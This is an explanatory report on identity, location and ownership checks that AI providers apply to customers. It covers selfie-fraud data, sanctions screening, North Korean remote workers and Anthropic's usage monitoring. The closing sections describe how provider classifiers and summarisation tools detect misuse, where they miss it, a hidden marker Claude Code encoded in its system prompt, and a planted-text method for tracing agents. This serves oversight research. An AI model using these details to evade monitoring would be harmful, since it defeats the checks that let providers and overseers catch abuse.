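Persona has published figures on slightly more than 27 million selfies from the first half of 2026, across many industries, that failed its liveness checks for fraud-related reasons. It divided the selfies by attack method. In a presentation attack, the fraudster holds something up to the camera, such as a printed photograph or a screen playing a video. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the camera's picture with another before it reaches the checking software.

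| Method | Without AI-generated content | With AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Injection | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) |

So most of the rejected attempts were crude, and more than three-quarters used no AI-generated face. Even people who used injection attacks submitted videos of real people about three times as often as AI selfies. Persona's product architect Coco Tang says many of the people in these videos were tricked into recording them, or took payment without fully understanding what the recording was for. In early 2025 Persona passed on reports of criminal marketplaces selling a person's details, documents and video selfies as a package for $12.

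Persona's count of rejections excludes fakes that passed, so readers cannot tell from it how often fraud succeeds. If AI-generated faces get through more often than printed photographs, they will make up a smaller share of the rejections than of all attempts. Persona also does not give the total number of selfies it checked, so readers cannot calculate a rejection rate.

Persona's figure of 27 million rejections counts attempts rather than people, and some fraud rings use bots to submit hundreds of thousands. Each client company sets its own threshold, so a selfie that fails at one might pass at another. Persona treated all the failures in its sample as fraud, so the total presumably includes some honest users. The figures also combine all the industries Persona serves, with no separate figure for AI providers. Persona has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious because it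 sells protection against these attacks, although it found that most of them are simple.

### Lent identities

A person who lends their identity for money can pass the check without forging anything, because the document is real, the face matches it, and the selfie is live. Somebody else then takes over the account.

In November 2026 several outlets reported a trade of this kind in Indonesia. The story began with a viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote, whose author claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to complete Claude's identity check so he could resell the accounts. Antipov, citing the Indonesian outlet Tirto.id, says nobody has independently confirmed that any deals connected with the post went through. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis dan Jasa KYC Claude* (2026), an Indonesian blog post, had already urged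 caution on November 9, noting that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed the story.

The evidence that people are selling such accounts is somewhat better. Antipov reports that the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts in the names of Indonesian residents, priced at 350 to 2,400 yuan depending on the subscription. The sellers did not promise that the accounts would survive later blocks. The advertisements do not prove that the accounts exist or that the named people agreed to lend their identities.

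A similar report came from Russia later that month. Antipov (2026), in *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается*, describes intermediaries who charged 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get a customer through the check, using citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan whom they recruited on building sites. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) attributes the details to the Telegram channel Baza.

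None of these reports identifies a state-backed buyer. The most likely customers are ordinary developers and the relay services that resell them access. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, finds that criminals in this market exploit ordinary and often disadvantaged people. An intelligence service could also buy from these sellers and could easily afford their prices. If it misused a purchased account, the verified name would lead investigators to the person whose identity was used, such as a villager or a building worker.

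A limit of one account per person, like OpenAI's, forces sellers to find someone new to lend an identity for each account. That slows the trade and raises prices, but it will not stop a buyer who needs only a few accounts. In September 2026, Persona introduced a service that re-examines suspicious identity checks after users complete them. It is not known whether Anthropic uses it, or how well Anthropic detects lent identities.

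### Intercepted checks

Criminals can also hijack a genuine identity check while the victim is completing it. GTG-50020, the operation that sought the unreleased Claude model, sent victims to websites that imitated real verification pages. The sites relayed everything to the real service, so the victims completed a genuine check. The operator captured their documents and the verified session (the logged-in connection that the service now trusted), then used that session from its own machines.

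The same operation automated account creation on exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity checks, and stored the verified accounts for later use. Anthropic describes GTG-50020 as financially motivated and does not say that it intercepted any of Claude's checks. The case shows that the method works against similar identity checks, and actors without a criminal motive could use it too. Unlike someone who lends an identity, the victim may not know that someone else is using the account.

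Here the document and the face are both genuine, so a stricter document check would not help, but protecting the login afterwards can. Since September 1, 2026, individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, or return to the standard level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A stolen password is then not enough to get in, but a member can still share the account by handing over the device.

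## Establishing where a customer is and who owns it

A passport shows who opened an account, but a provider that restricts access by region also has to know where the customer is, and one that restricts it by ownership has to know who controls the customer's company. American firms that trade abroad have faced both questions for decades because of economic sanctions. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, publishes a list of people and organisations with whom Americans may not deal. Americans must freeze, or "block", any property they hold that belongs to anyone on the list, so OFAC calls those listed "blocked persons". Other sanctions cover nearly all trade with a territory, such as Iran or North Korea.

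A company can be civilly liable for breaking these rules even without intent or knowledge, according to JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule*. Companies therefore check customers against the list before dealing with them, which is called sanctions screening.

### Matching names to a list

Screening software compares each customer's name with the names on the sanctions list, and repeats the comparison when either changes. It scores how similar two names are, because exact matching would miss too many people. Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire whom OFAC listed in April 2018, might sign up as Suleyman or write his name in Cyrillic. A member of staff reviews the closest pairs by comparing dates of birth and addresses. Lowering the score required for review catches more spellings but also flags more strangers with similar names.

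A seller cannot screen a customer whose name it never learns. In 2023 Microsoft settled with OFAC and the US Commerce Department over software and services that had reached blocked persons and customers in sanctioned territories. Microsoft sold much of this through resellers and did not always find out who the end customers were. Its screening software also missed some listed names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. An AI company that sells through a cloud marketplace can have the same problem, because checking the marketplace's owner does not identify the marketplace's customers.

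Customers may also give a false name. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break US export controls. It had sold its products to "Central South CAD Center", an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university to which the Commerce Department restricts exports. No similarity score would connect the two names. Some of Cadence's employees in China knew who the customer was, so the company already had the information it needed to screen the sales.

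A sanctions list also covers only people and organisations that a government has already identified, so the invented Lisbon analyst would be on one only if somebody had found out about her work.

### Locating a customer

Companies that enforce territorial sanctions have to work out where a customer is. They usually start with the network address, which commercial databases link to a country and often to a city. The phone number, the billing address, the country of the bank that issued the payment card, and the time zone set on the computer can support or contradict that location. A VPN disguises the network address but does not change the card or the computer's time zone.

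A customer's location can change after the account opens. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, which settled with OFAC in 2022, blocked people in sanctioned territories from opening accounts, but some customers opened accounts elsewhere and later traded from Iran. Kraken had the IP addresses that showed this but was not using them to block transactions. An AI provider that checks location only at sign-up would also miss customers who later use its service from a sanctioned territory.

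A company's own staff can also undermine its location checks. In December 2025 Exodus, which makes software for storing and exchanging cryptocurrency, settled with OFAC over help its support staff had given users in Iran, which sometimes included recommending a VPN. The staff knew where the users were, so OFAC's complaint did not depend on detecting a hidden location.

Some customers deliberately hide their location from AI providers. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that many developers in China reach Claude with foreign phone numbers and credit cards, and that sellers offer ready-made accounts on the shopping site Taobao. In the article, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the company uses a range of changing detection systems, including identity verification. He did not describe them in detail, which is understandable, since anyone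 who knows which signals a provider checks can try to falsify them.

### The 50 percent rule

Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company counts as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company is not on any list. Without this rule, a blocked person could evade a list of names by setting up a new company.

To apply the rule, a screener starts at the top of the ownership chain and adds up the blocked owners' stakes in each company. Any company that reaches 50 percent becomes a blocked person itself, and its entire stake in the next company then counts. In these invented cases, the third column shows the share that the blocked owners would have if the screener multiplied stakes down the chain:

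| Ownership | Is the last company blocked? | Share by multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocked people own 30 and 25 percent of a company | Yes, because their stakes add up to 55 percent | 55% |
| A blocked person owns 49 percent of a company and an unlisted partner owns 51 percent | No | 49% |
| A blocked firm owns half of a second firm, which owns half of a third | Yes, because the second firm is blocked and owns half of the third | 25% |
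| A blocked person owns 25 percent of each of two firms, which each own half of a third | No, because neither of the two firms is blocked | 25% |

In the last two cases, the blocked owner has the same economic interest in the company at the end of the chain, yet OFAC blocks only one of those companies. A company is blocked if every link between it and the blocked owner is a stake of at least half, however small the owner's economic interest becomes. With five links of exactly 50 percent, the company at the end would still be blocked, even though the owner's economic interest in it would be only about 3 percent.

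The rule can also block companies that pass a bank's ownership check. The four shareholders behind the invented Singapore software firm each own too little of it for a US bank to be required to identify them. But if two of the four were blocked persons, they would together own half of the firm's Shenzhen parent. The parent would then be blocked, and so would the Singapore firm, because the parent owns 80 percent of it. A bank that recorded only the firm's manager would not have the shareholders' names it needed to discover this.

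The 50 percent rule is based on ownership, not control, so a blocked person can run a company without causing it to be blocked. Under OFAC's 2014 guidance, however, Americans may not sign a contract with that company if the blocked person signs for it. Screening a company therefore also means screening the people who act for it.

### Owners who sell on paper

The second case in the table suggests that a blocked owner could try to avoid the rule by reducing a stake to 49 percent or handing it to somebody else. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) says that such a transfer changes nothing if the blocked person keeps an interest in the property. OFAC gives more weight to what happens in practice than to the legal form.

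Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest people, owned a Cypriot company called Sentimare. He transferred it to four Liechtenstein foundations, each with one of his four young children as its only beneficiary. On paper, he no longer owned the company. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, concluded that he had kept an interest in the foundations. It stopped their money from moving through American banks, and in June 2024 the United States added Sentimare and the foundations to its sanctions list because he controlled them.

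OFAC also penalises firms that accept such arrangements when they have reason to know whose money is involved. GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, managed an investment for Kerimov through his nephew after Kerimov came under sanctions. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not blocked, because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC called the opinion wrong, because GVA's managers had dealt with Kerimov and his nephew personally and knew whose money it was. In June 2025 it fined the firm $215,988,868, partly for failing to comply with a subpoena.

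A written assurance from the customer offers little more protection. IPI Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago, had a statement that its investor was not acting for anyone under sanctions, but according to Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, IPI's senior executives knew that the money came from Kerimov. IPI settled for $11,485,352 in December 2025. That month, a lawyer who had managed a trust connected to a sanctioned Russian settled for $1,092,000, despite also having taken legal advice.

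OFAC's guidance lists warning signs that somebody has sold property only on paper. They include a sale to a relative, a price that makes no commercial sense, a transfer just before or after the owner comes under sanctions, and vague answers about the former owner's role. No single sign is decisive, and the guidance does not have the force of law. The law firm Davis Polk says the guidance erodes the "bright line" that the 50 percent rule drew between ownership and control. According to Jenner & Block, another law firm, a company is certainly blocked if sanctioned people own at least 50 percent of it, but a company below that threshold may still need a closer look.

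The penalised firms dealt personally with the people involved, which most AI providers never do with their customers. A provider can ask who owns a company, but unlike OFAC, it cannot issue subpoenas to compel an answer. But a provider that can read a customer's requests may see evidence that a financial firm would not, such as reports addressed to an owner who had supposedly sold their stake. The warning signs could help the provider decide which corporate customers to question.

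### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 resembles OFAC's 50 percent rule, but it depends on where the owner is headquartered rather than whether the owner is on a list. OFAC's rule applies at 50 percent ownership or more, while Anthropic gives the example of companies "more than 50%" owned from unsupported regions. A joint venture split equally between a Shanghai company and a German one therefore falls outside Anthropic's example, though Anthropic could still exclude it under the rule's broader wording about control.

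Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to count indirect stakes. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60 percent of an Irish software firm. Multiplying the stakes gives 36 percent, so the Irish firm would pass the ownership test. If Anthropic follows the chain as OFAC does, the firm would fail, because each stake is a majority. The second reading fits Anthropic's concern about legal compulsion better, since a parent that controls each company in the chain can relay a government's instruction to the Irish firm.

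An Anthropic executive put the revenue lost because of the rule in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The technology news site The Decoder reported that the Financial Times expected the rule to affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

Anthropic's revised rules took effect on November 12, 2026, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes clarify existing rules. Russian media nevertheless reported a new ban on employees of Russian companies. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's page on supported regions and found no change. According to Meduza, the rules exclude companies registered in an unsupported region and their employees, even those who work in a supported country.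 The rules therefore exclude a programmer in Belgrade who works for a Moscow bank, but not a Russian citizen who works for a Serbian bank.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes the current policy as applying to any organisation that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. The example in the 2025 announcement mentioned only companies as owners. Including people removes a possible loophole for, say, a Singapore firm whose majority shareholder is a private investor in Shenzhen.

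Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports that Anthropic's restrictions on Russian companies also cover access through cloud platforms and resellers. Anthropic knows least about the customers who use these channels. For example, Amazon's form for Claude customers has no question about who owns the company. Kommersant also says that Anthropic tightened the rules to remove prohibited customers from its revenue before a stock market listing, but does not say where the company gave this explanation.

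The usage policy that took effect on the same day allows Anthropic to act on weaker evidence. Under the previous version, the company might restrict or close an account if it learned of a violation. The new version requires only suspicion and adds a warning as a milder response (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). This makes enforcement easier for a company that can rarely prove who is behind an account, but it also makes action against legitimate customers more likely, although warnings may limit the harm.

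A passport is poor evidence under these rules because they depend on location and ownership and do not mention nationality. In an article about checks on Chinese passports, EconoTimes reported that one user described passing an identity check on October 31, then facing a second review on November 12 and losing the account. Anthropic had published no totals for identity checks or closures by then, so outsiders could not tell whether its reviewers were treating passports as evidence of location. Sorting customers by nationality would be even harder. When a US order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Claude models, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, Greenberg Traurig noted.

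### The Singapore subsidiaries

Other American providers sell to companies that Anthropic excludes. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026), which reports on a Financial Times investigation. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of having ties to the Chinese military.

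The sales were lawful. Being on the 1260H list, which is separate from OFAC's, does not make a company a blocked person, so the 50 percent rule does not extend to its subsidiaries. The subsidiaries were also registered in Singapore, where both providers offer their services. They are therefore eligible under a rule based on location, but not under Anthropic's rule, which is based on ownership.

There are good arguments for selling to such a subsidiary. Its staff may do ordinary commercial work in a country that has no quarrel with the United States. It also buys under its own name, so the provider knows whose usage it is watching. If the provider refuses, the parent company can turn to intermediaries or use Chinese models, whose growth Free Malaysia Today links to the absence of American services in China. In Sputnik's *从禁运芯片到封禁账号* (2026), the Chinese electronics commentator Zhang Guobin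 argues that bans push demand into channels that nobody can supervise. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in criticising American restrictions, but his argument is reasonable and applies to careful state-backed customers as well as ordinary developers.

Anthropic's argument about legal compulsion applies to these subsidiaries too, because a Chinese parent can still control a company in Singapore. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of training its models on Claude's outputs without permission. A provider that sells to an Alibaba subsidiary has to examine the subsidiary's requests for signs of such copying or of work for the Chinese military. An ownership rule lets the provider close the account without proving misuse.

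A provider that screens customers by location rather than ownership admits more companies with possible state ties, so it relies more on monitoring what they do. Selling to the Singapore subsidiaries is therefore easier to justify when the provider can read their requests than when they have arranged for nobody to store them.

### The hidden marker in Claude Code

In 2026 Anthropic tried to identify Chinese users of Claude Code with an undisclosed check. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and connects directly to Anthropic by default, but a setting lets the user send requests through another address, known as a proxy. Relay services can use this setting, which hides the user's own network address from Anthropic.

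The hidden check in Claude Code avoided this problem by putting information about the user into the request. It ran only if the user had set a proxy, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two standard settings for mainland China, and searched the proxy's address for Chinese domains and the names of Chinese AI laboratories.

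Claude Code then recorded the results in its system prompt, the standing instructions it sends to the model with a user's request. Depending on what the check had found, the software changed the date format in the line that gives the date and replaced the apostrophe in "Today's date is" with a slightly different character. A person reading the line would not notice, but Anthropic could read the result if the relay passed on the prompt unaltered. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is called steganography.

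Programmers found the marker at the end of June by examining the software. The Decoder credits a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 with the first public report, while the security company Malwarebytes credits Thereallo, an independent developer who reverse-engineered the program. According to the Reddit post, the check had been present since version 2.1.91, released on April 2, and Anthropic had scrambled the code so that a simple text search would not find it. The release notes did not mention it.

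Much of the criticism concerned the secrecy. LegitMichel777 called the marker "a fundamental violation of user trust" and pointed out that Claude Code can read users' files and run commands on their computers. Someone who installs a program with that much access has to trust its maker not to hide functions in it. The developer Vincent Schmalbach wrote that, unlike ordinary usage reporting, this signal had no name and was not mentioned in a published policy. In the Sputnik interview, Zhang contrasted the hidden code with Anthropic's public commitments to transparency.

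Critics also doubted that the marker worked. The website Noqta noted that a skilled user could avoid it by changing the settings it read, so it was more likely to catch ordinary developers than a careful intelligence service. Schmalbach pointed out that companies use the same proxy setting for their own internal gateways. An engineer who had moved from Shanghai to Singapore and never reset her laptop's clock could therefore be marked while working lawfully through her employer's gateway. Even a correct result showed only a link to China, not state involvement.

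Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed on X that the marker existed. He called it an experiment launched in March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the marker "for a while", and would do so in the next day's release. According to Noqta, version 2.1.197 followed on July 2, again with no mention of the change in its release notes. After the removal, Malwarebytes reported that Anthropic had not yet published a detailed account of what happened.

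Anthropic had a practical reason to keep this secret, because a signal as easy to change as a time zone loses most of its value once people know about it. But a provider can tell customers that it collects device and network settings to detect prohibited access without listing each setting. Bank customers similarly know that the bank monitors transactions, but not which patterns trigger an alert.

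## What employers learned from North Korean remote workers

Employers have had to look for state-backed workers among their own staff. Thousands of North Korean technology workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. Many live in North Korea, China or Russia. Their government receives an estimated 85 to 90 percent of the money they bring in, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). Their income helps pay for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which 11 countries issued together in July.

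A worker applies for a job as somebody else, often an American whose identity the worker has stolen or rented. The employer sends a laptop to a home in the United States, where a paid helper, known as a facilitator, keeps it switched on and connected to the internet. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, but the employer sees it connecting from an American home. A home that hosts several of these laptops is called a laptop farm. The wages often go into an account that a helper controls, and the helper passes the money on.

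The US Treasury put the scheme's earnings at nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that the workers had infiltrated in the year to mid-2025, up 220 percent. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions. Neither figure includes workers whom nobody has found or suspected.

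### The Chapman case

Christina Chapman, an American living in Litchfield Park, Arizona, took part in one of the largest North Korean remote-worker schemes that the Justice Department has prosecuted. Someone recruited her through LinkedIn in 2020, according to WYSU's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025). From October 2020 to October 2023, she and the workers stole Americans' identities and used them to apply for remote jobs, often through staffing agencies. They gave false information to the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 times, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme*.

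The companies sent their laptops to Chapman's home, where she noted which company and identity went with each machine. She also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She forged payroll cheques in the names of the stolen identities, took other wages by direct deposit into her own accounts, and transferred money overseas. Much of the income appeared in tax records under the victims' names, which left more than 70 people with false tax liabilities.

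The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that North Korean workers used 68 stolen identities to get remote jobs at 309 American companies and two international businesses. The companies included an aerospace manufacturer, a carmaker and a major television network. The workers earned $17.1 million, or about $55,000 per company, so many of the jobs were probably short. Each identity was used at between four and five companies on average, but an employer that checked only its own records would not have noticed the reuse.

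Fox News reports that investigators noticed dozens of remote hires listing the same Arizona address, and company systems being used from unexpected countries. The Justice Department and the IRS did not explain in their announcements how investigators found the scheme. If the Fox account is right, the shared address was visible mainly to someone comparing records from several employers, since each company knew only where it had sent its own machines. Agents searched the house at that address in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops.

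Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. On July 24, 2025, Judge Randolph Moss sentenced her to 102 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. He also ordered her to forfeit $284,555.92 owed to the North Koreans and to pay a judgment of $176,850. Fortune (2025) reported that the judgment equals what she charged for her help, but Fox News puts her fees at $800,000 or more. Fortune (2025) also reported that Chapman said she had not known a sanctioned country was involved.

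### Smaller laptop farms and more helpers

The prosecutions have not ended the scheme. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. That is fewer than five devices per home, compared with more than 90 in Chapman's. The FBI says the workers now spread their laptops over more farms so that a single raid does less damage. Fewer hires therefore share an address, which weakens one of the clues in the Chapman case.

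In October the Justice Department announced charges against 14 people over a North Korean remote work scheme (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). Prosecutors accuse two Americans of helping workers earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026. Later that month a defence contractor pleaded guilty to lending his identity and top secret security clearance for almost 100 job applications, which had limited success (Kapko, 2026, *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*).

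Helpers also do more than they used to. The FBI's October 2026 guidance describes Americans who attend interviews on camera, give fingerprints, take urine tests or hand over social media accounts with years of genuine activity. Some workers now subcontract the job to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, and pay them a fraction of the salary. The employer may then never deal with a North Korean.

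### Signals from application to dismissal

The signals appear at different points in a job. Most of those in the table come from the FBI's 2026 publications and *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a legal guide from the law firm Holland & Knight (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives innocent reasons an employer might see each signal.

| Stage | What an employer may notice | Innocent explanation |
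|---|---|---|
| Application | The same CV, portfolio or referee's contact details under different names; a work history that changes between profiles | A shared template, or a recruiter who rewrote the CV |
| Interview | Refusal to appear on video; a face that does not match the photo ID; vague answers about a claimed home town | A poor connection, an old photograph, or a recent move |
| Delivery | A request to send the laptop to a new address soon after hiring | A stay with relatives |
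| Daily work | Remote-control software; logins from unexpected countries; a delay in typing; signs that several people share the account | Technical support, travel, or a slow network |
| Payroll | A bank account in another name or shared with another employee; frequent changes of bank; a request for cryptocurrency | A spouse's account, or a dispute with a bank |
| After dismissal | A new applicant with an old address or bank account, and experience that fits the vacancy unusually well | A friend of a former colleague |

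Interviewers can test some of these signals. Earlier FBI guidance (2025) recommended asking "soft" questions about where applicants live or studied, because someone using another person's biography may not know the details. Welling and colleagues advise employers to find a referee's contact details independently, since an applicant can supply an accomplice's phone number.

A typing delay appears only once the person has started work. Each keystroke travels from the worker's computer to the laptop in the United States before it reaches the company's systems, so it arrives later than it would from somebody sitting at the laptop. Amazon reportedly caught one worker through such a delay. The signal is useful because a helper's address and internet connection don't remove it, but it also appears when an honest employee connects to a work laptop from another room or city.

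When signals appear only after hiring, the worker already has access to the company's systems. The FBI says these workers almost always take company data, since most of them have to record their screens to account for their working day. Some have later extorted their employers.

### Why background checks missed them

A background check examines the history of the person named on the application, so a worker using a stolen identity can pass if the identity's real owner has a clean record and permission to work in the United States. E-Verify, the federal system for confirming permission to work, has the same weakness because it compares information from the employee's form with official records. A fingerprint check or drug test helps only if the person who takes it is the one who will do the job.

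The companies in Chapman's case hired the workers, so whatever checks they ran were not enough. But prosecutions are weak evidence of how often screening fails, because they mostly concern workers who got through. Chapman's associates also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies and generally failed, which may mean that stricter vetting works. The defence contractor's poor results are harder to interpret, since honest applicants also send many unsuccessful applications.

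The FBI now recommends "identity in depth", which means checking identity repeatedly throughout employment and combining signals too weak to act on alone. In the same guidance, it warns that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false positives. Legitimate remote employees also travel, move house and use remote-desktop software, and the FBI does not publish figures on how many of them these checks would flag.

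### What employers may not ask

US law limits how employers can use nationality to screen for North Korean workers. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, an employer with four or more employees generally may not prefer citizens in hiring unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The protected groups include citizens, refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents. The Act also bans discrimination by national origin at employers with four to 14 employees, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers larger ones, according to the Justice Department's *Types Of Discrimination*. National origin includes birthplace, ancestry and native language. An employer worried about North Korean schemes therefore may not reject an engineer for having a Korean accent.

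The law also lets new employees choose which acceptable documents to show when they prove their identity and permission to work. Employers of any size may not demand different documents, or reject ones that look genuine, because of a worker's citizenship, immigration status or national origin. As an example, the Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act’s Anti-Discrimination Provision* states that an employer may not require a citizen who appears "foreign" to produce a US passport.

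The FBI's October guidance mentions requiring a US passport as one way to make the scheme harder. Permanent residents and refugees cannot get one, so requiring it of every applicant would come close to a citizens-only rule. Checking a photo ID of the applicant's choice during a live video call carries less legal risk. Welling and colleagues recommend applying the same checks to everyone in similar roles and recording the objective reason for each decision, such as a mismatch between the stated location and the login location.

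Employers learn little about an applicant by filtering on name or nationality, because North Korean remote workers use other people's identities. The FBI warns that filtering out names associated with the scheme can block qualified applicants and harm the victims of identity theft.

Employers who are too lenient also face legal risk because, as Welling and colleagues point out, paying a North Korean worker can violate US sanctions. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) describes employers as caught between the two risks.

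These employment rules do not cover how an AI provider treats its customers, although other anti-discrimination laws may. The practical argument also applies to AI providers, because their customers can use borrowed identities too.

### The same workers as AI customers

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic reported finding such workers among their users. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes accounts whose users wrote CVs and cover letters for invented applicants. After apparently getting jobs, they used ChatGPT to write code and messages to colleagues. They also asked it for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls or logged in from the wrong country.

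OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, and said only that their behaviour matched published accounts of North Korean schemes. In June, OpenAI (2025) gave the same caveat about another group of banned accounts, some of which may have belonged to contractors working for the people running the scheme.

Anthropic (2025) reported in August that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies. They used it to create false identities, pass coding tests and do the work once hired. Anthropic argued that North Korea's capacity to train programmers had limited the scheme, and that AI removed this limit by letting people who could not write basic code hold technical jobs. Anthropic could see how much help its users asked for, so its evidence about them is good. Its claim about the scheme as a whole is less certain, because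 the FBI found a year later that workers were still paying freelancers to do their jobs.

### What an AI provider can borrow from employers

An employer can ask to see a worker's face again, has the address where it sent the laptop, and can watch months of work. An AI provider may have only text, a network address and a payment card. It ships nothing, so it has no delivery address to compare. Typing delay is also of little use, because a chat message normally reaches the model only after the user has finished it.

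Freelance marketplaces are a closer comparison to AI providers because they too never meet their account holders. The July 2026 alert has a separate list of signals for these platforms. Several apply directly to AI accounts, such as multiple accounts verified with one identity document, a payment account in a different name, and one account used from many network addresses within a short time. Others, such as staying logged in for days or working impossible hours, apply poorly because AI customers legitimately run automated tasks overnight.

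An AI provider has evidence that employers lack, because it may see the requests to write the polished CV and the plausible excuse for missing a video call that an employer receives. If one account prepares applications in five names, the provider can see all five, while each employer may see only one. Career advisers and recruitment agencies also write CVs for many people, so requests for cover stories are better evidence than the number of names.

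Strong evidence that a job applicant is fake does not establish that a state is involved. An American who secretly holds three remote jobs, or pays a programmer abroad to do one of them, can produce many of the same signals. The FBI argues that organised teams still point to North Korea, because no other country has devoted state resources and nationwide talent to this kind of fraud. A provider looking at one account may see only one person, and so may be unable to tell whether a team is involved.

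Subcontracting makes detection even harder. A freelancer in Lahore who uses Claude to finish a task for an American company may unknowingly be working for a North Korean who holds the job. The freelancer has a genuine passport and a real address in a supported country, and makes ordinary programming requests. Even if the provider closed the account, the North Korean could hire another freelancer.

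## Reading usage for signs of state work

Even when a customer's documents, location and owners look ordinary, a provider still has a record of what the customer asks the model to do. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024), the biggest challenge model companies face in finding new threats is telling adversaries' queries from ordinary ones.

### How providers watch

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. A classifier can check each request as it arrives and estimate how likely it is to involve weapons design, for example. The provider can then block the request or flag it for review. But a classifier mainly finds the kinds of harm it was trained to detect, and it often judges an exchange in isolation. A classifier that Anthropic built to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology also flagged harmless discussions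 of current events. Anthropic could correct these errors by having software review several flagged conversations together. State work is even harder to classify, because a press summary for a security ministry can read just like one for a bank.

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that summarised conversations and grouped similar ones so that staff could study patterns of use without reading everyone's messages. *Clio* (2024) reports that the tool found coordinated misuse that was invisible in any single conversation, and showed where existing classifiers flagged too much or too little. Grouping works less well on a lone operator whose requests blend into a large, harmless group.

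Anthropic later added hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries. This can expose a click farm, for example, whose individual requests look innocent. The software works from a description of known harms, but Anthropic also instructs it to flag plainly harmful activity that the description leaves out. Staff then read the conversations that seem most worrying, though a summary can omit an odd phrase that would have interested an investigator. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original text.

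Metadata, such as network addresses, login times and account creation dates, helps when the text is uninformative. Anthropic uses irregular metadata to find accounts that belong to relay services. In one case, a user in China was building software to plan attacks on air defences. Metadata and flagged content together linked the user to research institutions including the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences. But customers can falsify much of their metadata, and it rarely shows what the work is for.

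Some investigations begin with a tip from another company. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave OpenAI a lead on a probably Russian account that wrote articles about African politics, and OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a Kenyan propaganda operation. Tips started two of the nine influence investigations that Anthropic described in September 2026, and the company credits its own work for the other seven. Nobody knows how many operations were missed by both outside tips and internal investigation.

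*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace a harmful AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, to the account behind it. The provider sees the agent's calls to the model but not what it does elsewhere, while the victim sees the harm but not the account. An authorised investigator would plant distinctive text where the agent will read it, then ask the provider to search its logs for that text within a short period. In tests, simple markers worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to avoid detection. The method works only if the provider has kept the logs.

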